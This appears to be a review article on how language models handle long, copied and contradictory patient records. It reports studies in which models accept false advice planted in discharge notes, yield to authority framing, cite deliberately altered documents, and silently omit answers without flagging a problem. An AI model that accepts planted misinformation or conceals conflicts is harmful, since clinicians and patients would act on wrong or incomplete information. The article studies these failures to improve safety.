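| Retrieval, five visits | 60–70 | 74–80 | 86–94 | 27–43 |
| Timeline | 58–60 | 89–92 | 51–69 | 21–41 |
| Memory systems | 51–56 | 42–52 | 44–73 | 30–39 |
| Summary | 46–50 | 35–36 | 35–51 | 26–34 |
| Last visit only | 42–47 | 12–16 | 14–37 | 18–35 |

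The full history did best overall, and retrieval came close. The timeline was the best source for single laboratory values, probably because it had less text around each number. The summary lost most of the values, as expected at that length, and it still did poorly on questions that span several visits when doubled to 1,000 tokens. Questions about trends were hard with every format.

Another experiment in the paper is closer to Mrs Doyle's problem. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence in which a physician said a finding was consistent with a diagnosis. They then built the summaries and memories from the altered dialogues and asked about the link. Across 19 such cases, no model recovered the link from a summary, and none recovered more than one from a memory system. The shortened versions usually kept the laboratory finding but dropped its connection to the diagnosis.

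The sample was small, with 19 cases from 20 patients, but the result was almost the same for all four models. The sentences in those cases supported a diagnosis, whereas Mrs Doyle needs a sentence that casts doubt on her diagnosis. If the same thing happens with that sentence, her summary might mention both "atrial fibrillation" and "heart monitoring" without saying that the monitoring found no atrial fibrillation.

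In a variant, the sentence was added to the dialogue after the shortened versions were made. Models given the shortened versions inevitably missed it and always answered that there was no link, whereas with the full history they were right 87% to 94% of the time. Hospitals could easily run into the same problem. If software builds summaries overnight and a doctor removes a wrong diagnosis the next morning, an assistant that relies on those summaries will repeat the diagnosis for the rest of the day.

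A model wrote the histories in ClinTraceBench from coded fields, so they lack most of the copying and ambiguity of real notes. The benchmark is also a weak test of how systems handle contradictory entries. In 455 of the 495 questions in its task on contradictions, the correct answer is that the record contradicts itself. Always giving that answer would score 92%, which is higher than any of the tested systems scored.

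Sending the whole record when it fits avoids the losses from shortening, but it can also make answers worse. AlMannaa and colleagues tested four open models on questions about discharge summaries, once with only the relevant documents and once with the patient's other notes added. For three of the models, the extra notes made written answers less correct. The score of the strongest, QwQ 32B, fell from 82.0 to 75.5. When a ClinTraceBench question had no answer in the record, models indicated this 76% of the time if given the full history, compared with 92% if given only the last visit.

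### Removing copied text

Another way to save space is to delete repeated text. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) describes a program called TRACE that does this before a model reads the notes. Epic's database lists the templates and earlier notes that went into each note, but doesn't mark the exact passages. TRACE finds these passages by comparing the texts. It deletes template text and keeps only the first copy of anything that clinicians copied.

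The database's information on sources is incomplete, so TRACE also counts how often text repeats. It treats a sentence or paragraph of at least 50 characters as template text if it appears in the records of more than five patients, and as copied if it appears more than once in one patient's record.

TRACE removed 47.3% of all characters from the full histories of 1,000 Stanford patients, or about 220,000 tokens per patient. Two physicians reviewed samples of the text it had identified as template material and judged that at most 6.6% of the characters were a clinician's own writing. Models extracted facts about as well from the shortened notes as from the originals. Cahoon and colleagues measured this with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses facts or adds wrong ones. Average F1 rose by 0.004 for liver transplant patients and fell by 0.009 for obstetric patients.

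For Mrs Doyle, this would remove most copies of "atrial fibrillation", so one doctor's suspicion would no longer look like the opinion of thirty doctors. The remaining copy would keep its original date.

But the rules can delete corrections too. Suppose a heart clinic reports every normal result with the sentence "No atrial fibrillation was detected during the monitoring period." Once that sentence has appeared in six patients' records, TRACE deletes it from all of them as template text. Keeping only the first copy of a repeated sentence can also cause errors. If a doctor lowers a dose in March and restores it in June with the same sentence that an earlier note used, TRACE removes the June sentence, and the lower dose looks like the latest one.

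The extraction tests would probably not reveal such errors, because a single mention anywhere in the record can answer test questions such as whether a liver patient had a given condition. Copied text made up most of what TRACE flagged, but Cahoon and colleagues did not measure how accurately TRACE identifies it because no reliable reference exists.

### Turning coded data into text

Coded entries need converting as well. A FHIR resource is a nested block of field names, codes and values, and a developer can pass it to the model as it is or rewrite it. Pator (2026), in *Serialisation Strategy Matters*, tested whether the choice affects medication reconciliation. The test used 200 computer-generated patients, each with between 1 and 16 active medicines. Five open-weight models had to list each patient's active medicines from one of four formats:

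- the FHIR data in its original form (JSON)
- a table sorted by date
- plain sentences, with active medicines first under their own heading
- a timeline with one line per prescription, oldest first

The format mattered a lot for the smaller models. Mistral-7B had an average F1 of 0.72 with the original data and 0.91 with plain sentences. The largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, scored 0.996 with the original data and 0.985 with sentences, but only 0.87 with the timeline. Part of that drop came from strict marking, which counted a medicine as wrong if the model added its code to the name. A fifth model, trained further on medical papers, produced no usable answers.

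The models left out active medicines more often than they added wrong ones. The smaller models got much worse once patients had more than about 7 to 10 active medicines. Mistral-7B found 96% of the medicines for patients with one active medicine, but only 24% for patients with 11. Llama-3.1-8B fell to roughly 80% for patients with ten or more, while the 70B model stayed close to perfect up to 16. The number of years in the medication history made no difference. Pator concludes that small models have trouble writing out a long list, even when they can read the input. The figures for long lists are based on few patients, since half of the patients had five active medicines or fewer.

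The test doesn't cover Mrs Doyle's problem, so the result doesn't show that hospitals with a large model can avoid it. The test's correct answer was every medicine with the status "active". Her record marks both warfarin and apixaban as active, so a model would get full marks for listing both. The models also received only prescriptions, so their input would not have included a note saying "stop warfarin".

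The conversion also removed some useful information. In all four formats, Pator left out administrative fields, including the one that records who requested the medicine. That makes sense when the task is to copy out a list, but when two prescriptions conflict, it would help to know that one came from the heart specialist who made the switch and the other from an automatic renewal. Diagnoses also lose useful information if the converter drops the field that shows whether anyone has confirmed them.

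### Letting the model query the record

An agent can avoid some of these losses by requesting data as it needs them. It can also have a program do the counting and filtering, which language models did poorly in *Large language models are poor clinical administrators* (Klang, Sorin and colleagues, 2026). The study tested nine models on tables of emergency department visits from New York's Mount Sinai hospitals. Each table had 5 to 25 rows and 5 to 25 columns, and the models had to count the visits that met one condition or filter them by several, including exclusions.

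In the filtering task, GPT-4o was right 49.4% of the time when it answered directly and 77.4% when it reasoned step by step. More rows made the task much harder, while more columns had little effect. Even with step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from about 95% on the smallest tables to below 60% on the largest.

The models then wrote Python code for the same task, and the researchers ran it. GPT-4o and the Qwen-2.5 models now got nearly everything right. Other models often failed to return the code in the required form, and Llama-3.3-70B failed to do so in 98% of attempts. Klang and colleagues tried the code method only 50 times per model, compared with 1,250 for each other method. The models are also old, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes on tables this small. Code should still have an advantage on long tables, because a program's count stays accurate as the table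 grows.

A program can run a query correctly even when it is the wrong query. For Mrs Doyle, an agent might ask for her active anticoagulants, her latest kidney result and the diagnosis that justifies the treatment. It would get two drugs, an up-to-date kidney result and "atrial fibrillation, active". Each result matches the record, but none shows that she ever had heart monitoring. If the agent decides that it has enough to answer, it will never read the monitoring report.

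Unlike the other methods, an agent can retrieve more of the record after its first search. Two active anticoagulants are a clear sign that something is wrong, and by searching the notes for "warfarin" the agent could find the instruction to stop it. The diagnosis has no such sign, so the agent would have to look for the evidence behind it without being prompted. This would be easier if the record linked the diagnosis to the monitoring report, because a request for one could return both.

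## How models choose between entries that disagree

Suppose the selection put every entry the model needs into Mrs Doyle's prompt: the diagnosis, the heart monitoring report that casts doubt on it, both anticoagulants, and the note to "stop warfarin, start apixaban". The model still has to work out which entries describe her today.

The model may fail to notice that two entries conflict, or it may notice and rely on the wrong one. It may also rely on the right one without mentioning the conflict, so the clinician never learns that the record needs correcting.

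### Resolving a conflict step by step

A careful reader would go through roughly these steps.

1. Identify the fact in dispute. "Suspected atrial fibrillation" in 2019 and "no atrial fibrillation on monitoring" in, say, 2020 can both be true. The conflict is between the monitoring report and the problem list, which gives atrial fibrillation as an active diagnosis.
2. Place each entry in time, by when somebody made the observation. Last week's note is recent, but its sentence about atrial fibrillation goes back to 2019.
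3. Mark each entry as past, active or planned. The warfarin is past and the apixaban is active. "Consider stopping apixaban if her kidneys get worse" is a plan that nobody may have carried out.
4. Weigh the source. A long stretch of heart monitoring is better evidence about her rhythm than one doctor's impression. On the question of which tablets she takes each morning, Mrs Doyle is a better source than either list.
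5. Discount copies. Thirty notes that repeat one doctor's suspicion count as one.
6. Say whether the conflict remains. The two anticoagulant entries have a clear explanation, because a note records the switch. The diagnosis stays uncertain, because the monitoring may have missed an episode.

These steps only settle what the record supports. Medical guidance can conflict with the record too, which is a separate problem.

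An entry's wording can make its source seem more reliable than it is. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models weigh evidence differently when the text claims a source for it, even if nothing in the text confirms the claim. A model might therefore give too much weight to a copied phrase such as "atrial fibrillation, per cardiology", even if no cardiologist made the diagnosis.

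### Contradictions between notes and tables

EHR-ReasonCon is a benchmark that tests whether software notices when a hospital note disagrees with the coded tables for the same patient. Kwon, Kim and colleagues built it from 105 MIMIC-III notes (*Towards Error-Free EHRs*, 2026). Its forerunner, EHRCon (2024), mostly tested whether a value or event in a note, such as a white blood cell count of 10.0 or a dose of vancomycin, also appears in the tables. EHR-ReasonCon adds statements that take more interpretation. For example, a note might say that a fever settled after an antibiotic, while the tables contain only temperatures and administration times.

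Eight trained annotators marked 8,042 items in the notes and searched 14 tables for evidence on each. Two people worked on every note and consulted physicians on difficult cases. The tables did not support 2,195 of the items (27%). The share was 42% in discharge summaries and 16% to 17% in physicians' and nurses' notes. An item counts as inconsistent if the tables contradict it or contain nothing to support it, so not all of these are contradictions.

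Kwon and colleagues also wrote a program, EHR-Inspector, that uses a language model to do the same job. The model splits the note into passages and turns phrases such as "postoperative day 3" into dates. It picks out the items that the tables could contain and labels each one past, active or planned. It then keeps only the active ones, because the tables usually cover just the current hospital stay. Finally, it searches the tables and labels each item consistent or inconsistent.

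The results below are for discharge summaries and use CheckEHR, the earlier program for EHRCon, as the comparison. Recall is the share of the annotators' items that a program found and labelled correctly. Precision is the share of the program's own items that it labelled correctly. A language model judged the labels and accepted any clinically plausible reading. Practitioners who checked a sample agreed with 95% of its judgements.

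| Language model | CheckEHR: recall / precision (%) | EHR-Inspector: recall / precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 29 / 60 | 30 / 59 |
| MedGemma 27B | 18 / 55 | 49 / 45 |
| Qwen3 32B | 26 / 63 | 56 / 65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49 / 65 | 77 / 72 |

Even with the best of these models, EHR-Inspector missed or mislabelled more than a fifth of the items. Recall fell to 69% under a stricter rule that required an exact match with the annotation. EHR-Inspector did better on the simpler EHRCon items, where its F1 was 0.86 and CheckEHR's was 0.61. All four models are well behind the best ones available in late 2026, so current models would probably score higher.

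In a sample of 100 errors per model, the most common error for every model was reaching a conclusion before it had gathered enough evidence from the tables. When Kwon and colleagues removed the step that labels whether something is past, active or planned, recall rose slightly, from 77% to 80%, but precision fell from 72% to 63%, because the program began to check old history and future plans against current tables.

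Because that same step discards past items, EHR-Inspector would not check whether a suspicion from 2019 in Mrs Doyle's record was ever confirmed. The benchmark also doesn't test whether a model can tell which side of a conflict is right. Its recall scores cover consistent and inconsistent items together, so they don't show what share of the real conflicts a model found.

### Entries from another patient

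Some entries conflict with the rest of a record because they belong to another patient. *Clinical Agents Don't Care* tested whether agents notice this, using emergency department data from MIMIC-IV. The agents had to copy diagnosis codes from the headers of ten visits by one patient into that patient's record, and could write "UNKNOWN" if they were unsure. The researchers altered one of the ten visits, either by replacing its whole header with another patient's or by changing the patient's age or one digit of the medical record number.

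GPT-4.1 wrote "UNKNOWN" for the swapped header in 17.4% of runs and never caught the subtler changes. GPT-4.1-nano caught 4.4% of the swapped headers and less than 1% of the other changes. GPT-5-chat never identified a mismatch, although it left out its response in 12.6% of cases. The study covered six models and 1.2 million tool calls, so these low rates are unlikely to be due to chance.

These results may partly reflect the task. The agents' job was to copy codes, and an explicit instruction to compare identities might have helped. The models are also from 2025. But hospitals do not need a language model for this check, since an ordinary program can compare two record numbers exactly.

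### Placing entries in time

After noticing a conflict, a model often needs dates to resolve it. *TIMER* (Cui, Unell and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of questions that draw on several visits. In one example, the model must explain why a patient with lung cancer went from chemotherapy to a targeted drug and back again. The tumour became resistant to the targeted drug, but this appears in the middle of the record, so a model that relied only on the beginning and end would miss it.

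Models that took the test included irrelevant old data, got trends wrong and mixed up the order of events. Earlier tests could easily have missed such problems. In MedAlign, a set of instructions written by clinicians, Cui and colleagues found that 55% of the instructions concerned the last quarter of the patient's timeline. They measured an entry's position like this:

position = (date of entry − start of record) / (end of record − start of record)

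If Mrs Doyle's record runs from 2009 to 2026, monitoring in 2020 falls 11/17, or about 65%, of the way through it. MedAlign has relatively few questions about that part of a record.

When language models wrote test questions from patient records, they favoured the start and end of the timeline by default and neglected the middle. To correct this, Cui and colleagues controlled which dates the questions covered, then trained models further on those questions. This raised scores by 7.3% on MedAlign and 9.2% on their own TIMER benchmark. A model wrote both the training questions and the TIMER questions, so the gain on MedAlign is more convincing.

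Models seem to use explicit timestamps well but have trouble inferring times that the record leaves implicit. *LongMedBench* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found this in tests of agents on 335 patients from MIMIC-IV, who averaged nearly 20 hospital stays each. Search and memory systems helped the agents find facts, but the agents' decisions still depended heavily on the immediate context.

Models can also misjudge an entry by missing a single word that implies when something happened. In *Standardizing Longitudinal Radiology Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation* (2026), a model had to mark which sentences in radiology reports referred to earlier findings. It made 30 clear errors in 1,975 sentences, 28 of them from ignoring a word such as "old" that only implied a time. That error rate is low, but an old stroke and a new one need very different treatment.

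*CliniCIRCA* (2026) turns mental health notes into timelines. Reviewers found mistakes about time in 50 of 52 notes. In 151 cases, the software linked a medicine from before the admission to the date of the admission itself. If that happened to Mrs Doyle's warfarin, which she had already stopped, the drug would look current. A second model checked the timelines but missed 169 of the 175 errors of this type, which include 24 about patient demographics.

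A longer context window doesn't reliably fix these problems. *Large Language Models with Temporal Reasoning for Longitudinal Clinical Summarization and Prediction* (Kruse, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that longer windows helped open models take in more of the record but did not consistently improve their reasoning.

Mistakes also cluster by patient. *ObGynLongBench* (2026) tested 17 models on 240 patients who each had two decision points in the same pregnancy. A model that got the first decision wrong was more likely to get the second one wrong. So when a clinician asks a follow-up question about the same patient, the answer is a less independent check on the first one than it might seem.

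### The order of entries and misleading documents

A model may answer differently depending on whether a record lists the same entries oldest first or newest first. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,050 published case reports. The models received one finding at a time and could either wait for more or choose one of ten diagnoses. Shuffling the findings that came before the decisive one changed the outcome in 29.0% to 52.9% of comparisons, depending on the model.

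Those figures overstate the effect of order on a model that has read everything, because many runs ended before the model saw the decisive finding. When both runs in a pair reached that finding, their outcomes still differed in 6% to 21% of cases for eight of the nine models. (The ninth usually answered too early to give a useful figure.) That is a large effect for a change that adds no information. Case reports are much tidier than patient records, though, and their findings don't usually contradict each other.

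The team also inserted a finding that favoured a wrong diagnosis, in a strong and a weak version. In one case, a man's hearing loss came from a fungus ball in the middle ear, but the inserted test result suggested trapped fluid. Across 318 cases, final accuracy was up to 26.7 percentage points lower with the strong version than with the weak one. Some of the added belief in the wrong diagnosis remained after the model had received all the original evidence.

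*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) gave agents records in which one document had been altered to contradict the rest. In one scenario, a transfer letter from another hospital named the wrong side for a collapsed lung. The agents opened the altered document in 83% of 774 runs. They opened it just as often in runs that ended well as in runs that ended with a severe error, so how they used the document mattered more than whether they found it. In 58% of the severe errors in written statements, the agents cited the altered document as their source.

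A citation would not help the clinician catch the error in such a case, because the letter does name that side. The clinician would have to open the other documents too. The study doesn't show how often the agents noticed the contradiction before choosing wrongly. An agent must open both documents to notice it, but can open both without comparing them.

### What copies do to the arithmetic

Copied text can make one observation look like several. A simple calculation shows how misleading this could be, using invented figures for Mrs Doyle.

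Suppose that before reading the notes, a doctor would put the probability that she has atrial fibrillation at 20%. As odds, that is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Suppose also that an independent note suspecting the condition is four times as likely if she has it as if she doesn't. Such a note multiplies the odds by 4:

odds = 0.25 × 4 = 1, so the probability is 1/(1 + 1) = 50%

Now imagine that the same note appears five times in the record because of copying. The copies contain no new observation, so the probability should stay at 50%. A reader who treats all five as independent multiplies by 4 each time:

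odds = 0.25 × 4⁵ = 256, so the probability is 256/257 = 99.6%

The mistake also makes the monitoring report nearly useless. If a clear result divides the odds by 5, a reader who counted the note once would then put the probability at about 17% and probably question the apixaban, while one who counted it five times would still put it at 98%.

The text alone can't always show whether matching entries should count as one piece of evidence or several. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that no fixed rule can be right for both copies and independent confirmations if its only inputs are what the reports say and how accurate each one is. With the figures above, two identical notes should put the probability for Mrs Doyle at 50% if one is a copy, and at 80% if two doctors examined her separately. To tell these cases apart, a reader needs to know each entry's provenance, meaning who or what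 produced it, when, and from which source.

Record assistants may become more confident in a diagnosis each time it is repeated in the record, but this is only a hypothesis. The closest studies either used material other than patient records or measured something other than confidence.

Liu and colleagues added copied human-written text to patient records, up to half of the final record, and found that summaries of the hospital stay were about as good as before. This is mildly reassuring, but the copied passages were not selected for errors, and one wrong diagnosis would barely change the score for a whole summary.

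Feng and colleagues compared repeating an earlier finding with adding an irrelevant sentence, such as a remark about the weather. The model's next response differed between the two versions in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons. Repetition therefore had some effect that irrelevant text did not, but the experiment didn't measure whether the model's confidence in a diagnosis rises with each copy.

The most precise test did not involve medicine. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) had models estimate the probability of a yes-or-no fact from six reports by two sources. Each report was right 65% of the time. The prompt stated how strongly the reports from one source depended on each other, so the correct answer could be calculated exactly.

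Three agreeing reports count as three if they are independent, as one if they are pure copies, and as something in between if they are partly dependent. Entries in patient records can be partly dependent too, since a doctor may copy an old sentence but also take the patient's pulse. At two intermediate levels of dependence, the three reports should have counted as 1.70 and 1.27 independent reports, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol matched both values almost exactly.

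Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave three pure copies the weight of about 2.9 independent reports. It also gave three independent reports a weight of 3.9, so it overreacted to agreement in general as well as to copying. GPT-6 Luna gave the reports too little weight at intermediate levels of dependence. Shao and colleagues ran Haiku and Luna with reasoning switched off, which may explain part of the gap between these models and Opus and Sol. The good results for Opus and Sol may not carry over to patient records, which don't show how strongly their notes depend on each other.

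Telling models to count each source once brought Haiku's answers closer to the correct ones when the reports were copies. When the reports were independent, the instruction made the answers of Opus, Sol and Haiku worse because it led them to discard real evidence. In a hospital, it could lead a model to treat three separate heart tracings from one clinic as a single piece of evidence.

Models can also recognise that two documents share a source and still count them as independent evidence. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) showed this with published clinical trials, where one trial can produce several papers. GPT-5.5 was given the claim that erenumab reduces migraines and a report of a trial called STRIVE. Asked which of two further papers came from an independent trial, it answered correctly 10 times out of 10. But in a separate task that required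 combining the evidence, it marked a later analysis of STRIVE as independent support 5 times out of 5.

The same thing happened with two other claims, on asthma and kidney disease. In each of two further cases, telling the model to group papers by trial reduced the error from 4 out of 5 to 0 out of 5. These are few cases, and repeated runs on the same input only show that the behaviour is stable. A later analysis can also contain new details, unlike a pasted sentence. Krishna and colleagues mention a similar finding from *When Facts Change*, that larger models could describe a relevant difference in time but did not consistently use it in their predictions.

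How software divides text into records also affects how much weight a model gives that text. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026), splitting the same content into separate records increased its effect by 10 to 33 percentage points. Wrongly merging records that should have been separate reduced the effect by 9 to 32 points. The study did not use patient records, but a hospital system that passes every note to the model as a separate document might unintentionally increase the weight of copied text.

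### Choosing correctly without telling the clinician

An assistant can also resolve a conflict correctly but not mention it in the answer. If a clinician asks which anticoagulant Mrs Doyle is on, the assistant might reply "apixaban", which matches the latest prescription. But a clinician who isn't told about the open warfarin entry has no reason to close it, and the pharmacy may keep dispensing warfarin.

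*Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents* (2026) criticises several benchmarks for medical agents, including FHIR-AgentBench and MedAgentBench, for treating the record as infallible. An agent does well on them by matching the record it receives, so a reply based on an outdated entry can still get full marks.

GPT-5-chat's missing responses in the patient-identity test have a similar drawback. Leaving out a code may keep it out of the wrong chart, but the omission doesn't warn anyone that the record contains another patient's data. For Mrs Doyle, a more useful reply would name apixaban, say that warfarin is still marked active although a note records that it was stopped, and give the note's date so the clinician can check it.

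## When the record conflicts with medical knowledge

A record can contain bad medical advice even when none of its entries conflict. Suppose Mrs Doyle's 2012 care plan includes daily low-dose aspirin to prevent a first heart attack, as doctors often advised at the time. Guidelines now recommend against starting aspirin for this purpose at her age because it can cause serious bleeding, and apixaban adds to that risk. No other entry contradicts the plan, so comparing entries would not reveal the problem.

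Some advice in patient records was already wrong when it was entered. A clinician may have misremembered a rule, or an AI scribe may have invented one. The model cannot safely check this advice against its own knowledge either, because its training text includes guidance that experts have since withdrawn.

### Why assistants follow the supplied text

Language models sometimes invent facts. Developers try to prevent this by giving the model documents and telling it to answer from them. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) note that people generally regard systems built this way as more accurate in medicine. ChatEHR's instruction to answer only from the patient's notes is a strict version of this approach.

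The instruction makes sense for facts about the patient, because a model's training data contains none of them. *MedBeads* (2026), a proposal for reorganising patient records, separates general medical knowledge from what applies to one patient at one time.

Records also contain medical claims. The 2012 care plan is good evidence that a doctor recommended aspirin, but poor evidence that the patient should take it now. An assistant allowed to use only the notes can repeat the advice but cannot correct it.

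*HealthContradict* (2025) compared models' answers to biomedical questions with and without supplied text. Correct text raised the accuracy of the second-best model by 3.8 percentage points. Every model did worst when it received only incorrect text.

### False advice in discharge notes

Omar, Sorin and colleagues at Mount Sinai tested how language models respond to false advice in a patient's notes. Their study, published in The Lancet Digital Health in February 2026, ran more than 3.4 million prompts on 20 models. Two physicians took a set of real discharge notes from MIMIC and added one invented recommendation to each. In an example from Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the note included advice that patients with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus drink cold milk. The team also used health myths from social media and 300 short clinical scenarios.

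With a neutral prompt, the models accepted the false advice in 46.1% of cases for discharge notes and 8.9% for Reddit posts, according to Dennstädt in *Medical False Statements*. According to *accessing llm vulnerability to medical misinformation*, that prompt asked the models to identify incorrect or fabricated medical information, so they missed these errors even when told to look for them. A doctor who asks for a summary of a discharge letter does not tell the model to look for errors.

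The difference may arise partly because models give more weight to doctors than to the internet, but the two sets also contained different claims. Training text probably includes many rebuttals of a popular Reddit myth, but few or none of a rule that two physicians made up for a study.

The tests that changed only the framing are better evidence. Acceptance rose when the prompt appealed to authority. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) quotes one example, "I'm a senior clinician and I endorse this recommendation as valid". Acceptance fell by almost 20 percentage points on average when the prompt appealed to the claim's popularity instead.

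GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims overall, while Gemma-3-4b-it, a much smaller model, accepted more than 60%. Models further trained on medical text did consistently worse than the general ones, according to The Lancet's *Large language models and misinformation*. One of them, MediPhi, accepted no false claims, but only because it refused to answer almost everything. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so today's best models may well do better. The study did not examine whether the errors would have harmed patients.

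### Evidence for impossible treatments

Supplied text can override even knowledge that a model clearly has. Mo and colleagues started with 203 questions based on Cochrane reviews, which pool the results of clinical trials. Each question asked whether a treatment gave a higher, lower or similar result compared with an alternative. They used GPT-5-mini to replace the treatment's name throughout the question and the trial reports with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object or a toxic substance. For example, an altered trial might describe injecting people with a bowling ball. This produced 809 altered items.

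Nine models answered the questions and could choose "uncertain". Without the trial reports, they sometimes chose it for the implausible treatments. With the reports, they answered much as they did for the real treatment, even when the treatment described was mustard gas. Telling the models to be sceptical made little difference. They still chose "uncertain" less than 13 percentage points more often for the altered treatments than for the real ones.

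Some responses explained the problem away, for instance by suggesting that "SIM card" might refer to a flat, absorbable material. For toxic substances, up to 80% of responses did not indicate that anything was wrong.

Mo and colleagues tried two remedies on two small models. The first used a separate model to flag implausible evidence. The second had each tested model answer from its own knowledge, then gave it that answer along with the evidence. Both remedies slightly increased uncertainty, but the tested models still tended to accept the evidence.

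These results are less damning than they sound because the prompt asked what the supplied studies showed, and a model that reported their findings followed the instructions. Accepting a made-up word is also reasonable, since it could be the name of a new drug. Still, a useful assistant would point out that a trial report presents a poison as a treatment. Most errors in real care plans are much less obvious than a bowling ball, so models may be even less likely to flag them.

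### How well models know current guidance

Guidance can change within months. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a change to an American thyroid cancer guideline. Under version 5.2024, a doctor might have ordered a whole-body scan for some patients before choosing a treatment. Version 1.2025 added that immediate radiotherapy or drug treatment may be best if the cancer is invading nearby organs or growing fast. A model that relies on the older version could recommend a harmful delay and support it with evidence that was once valid.

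An assistant that checked care plans against its own knowledge would need that knowledge to be current. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with TempoMed-Bench, 721 multiple-choice questions about recommendations that changed between editions of a guideline. The options were the current recommendation, the outdated one, two that were never right, and "I don't know".

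GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the outdated one 15.1%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 54.9% and 25.3%. GPT-4o chose the outdated recommendation only 7.6% of the time, but it answered "I don't know" to more than a third of the questions.

Accuracy fell steadily for more recent guidelines, with no sharp drop at a model's training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that older guidelines have had more time to accumulate citations, so they appear more often in training text. This makes it risky to let a model overrule the record. If a specialist's note from last month follows a new recommendation, the model may replace that recommendation with the old one.

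The models were even worse at recalling what earlier editions recommended. Their accuracy on those questions was 25% to 54% of their accuracy on current guidance. An assistant needs to know the earlier recommendations to tell whether a doctor's old plan followed the standard at the time or made an exception.

In another test, the models had to judge whether the old and new recommendations applied in each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old recommendation to the new one at the right time for only 3.6% of the guideline changes. The scoring was strict, because all 54 answers for a change had to form a consistent pattern, so a few stray answers could cause a failure.

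Search tools did not always help. GPT-5's accuracy on current guidance rose from 79.7% to 85.3% with one toolkit, ToolUniverse, but fell to 76.6% with another, Biomni. The 79.7% baseline is higher than the 70.7% above, apparently because it leaves out unusable and "I don't know" answers. In one failure, the model found the right guideline but also retrieved other web pages, and then answered wrongly.

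In *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on an earlier benchmark, DriftMedQA (also known as ConflictMedQA). The model endorsed 90% of current recommendations but rejected only 39.5% of outdated ones. The team wrote the outdated versions themselves, and a model that tends to agree with whatever it is told would produce the same pattern.

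### Updating an old recommendation

In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested how models use the right new guideline once software has found it and given it to them. They used 1,709 real changes to guideline recommendations. In the full-evidence condition, which produced their main results, the model received the earlier recommendation, its year and supporting passages from the updated guideline, and had to write the new recommendation. One comparison condition gave the model only the earlier recommendation, and another gave it neither document.

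GPT-5 graded each response on whether it reflected the change, whether it was clinically correct, and whether it included every important detail, such as who is eligible and how strong the recommendation is. The table gives the percentage of responses that met each standard for 4 of the 14 models.

| Model | Reflected the change | Clinically correct | Included every important detail |
|---|---|---|---|
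| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4 | 74.0 | 50.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8 | 80.2 | 58.5 |
| MedGemma-27B | 94.1 | 82.6 | 60.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0 | 91.6 | 77.9 |

Even GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the study, gave a clinically incorrect recommendation about one time in twelve when its prompt included the new evidence.

Missing details were a much bigger problem than outdated advice. Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in only 5.9% of its responses. The rate was 3.0% when the guideline had added a new recommendation, but around 10% when it had changed a recommendation's strength or the group of patients it covered. The advice on Mrs Doyle's aspirin changed in this last way, since guidelines narrowed the group of patients who should start the drug.

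Telling Qwen3-4B to put the new evidence first reduced outdated content to 4.3% and raised clinical correctness to 82.6%. The share of responses with every important detail rose only slightly, from 58.5% to 59.3%.

An omission doesn't always make the advice wrong. Two physicians checked 300 responses and judged 144 incomplete, and 61 of those also clinically incorrect. The physicians were an orthopaedic surgeon and a cardiac surgeon, so many of the guidelines were probably outside their specialties. GPT-5 also helped build the benchmark it graded, although the physicians found a similar gap between how often responses reflected a change and how often they included all of it.

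### Answering from the medical literature

Some systems search journal articles as well as guidelines, and articles often disagree. *Contradictions in Context* (Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on six questions about each of 1,476 medicines, covering subjects such as dose and side effects. The correct answers were the text of the medicines' official patient leaflets, taken from Australia's medicines regulator. Software searched PubMed, a large index of medical papers, for abstracts from 1975 to 2025. The models then answered from the five abstracts that best matched the question, the five that most contradicted the other search results, or the five that contradicted them least.

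Every model's answers shared fewer words with the leaflet when the abstracts were contradictory. Mixtral's overlap score fell by about 20%, from 0.163 to 0.131. The paper reports an average fall of 18.2%, but the average calculated from the scores in its results table is about 12%.

Contradictions probably explain only part of that fall. The least contradictory abstracts also led to lower scores than the best-matching ones, and scores with the most contradictory abstracts were only about 4% lower still. Most of the fall may therefore come from using less relevant abstracts. Word overlap is also a crude measure of safety, because an answer can share most of its words with the leaflet and still give the wrong dose.

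The experiment can't separate the harm done by a document's age from the effect of its relevance, because the ranking of best-matching abstracts favoured newer ones. Restricting the search to recent papers might not help much, because about half or more of the abstracts from 2010 onwards had high contradiction scores, a larger share than in earlier decades.

### When the unusual entry is right

Making assistants less likely to accept notes, an obvious response to the Mount Sinai results, could cause them to reject real exceptions to usual care. For example, a patient with chronic lung disease may have a care plan that sets an oxygen target of 88% to 92%. That is too low for most people, but more oxygen can be dangerous for some patients with this disease. A model that "corrected" the target to the usual range could cause serious harm.

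*MedEinst* (2026) is a benchmark for a similar mistake in diagnosis. It pairs a typical case with a nearly identical one in which a few decisive details point to a different disease. A model makes the mistake if it diagnoses the typical case correctly and then gives the same diagnosis for the altered one.

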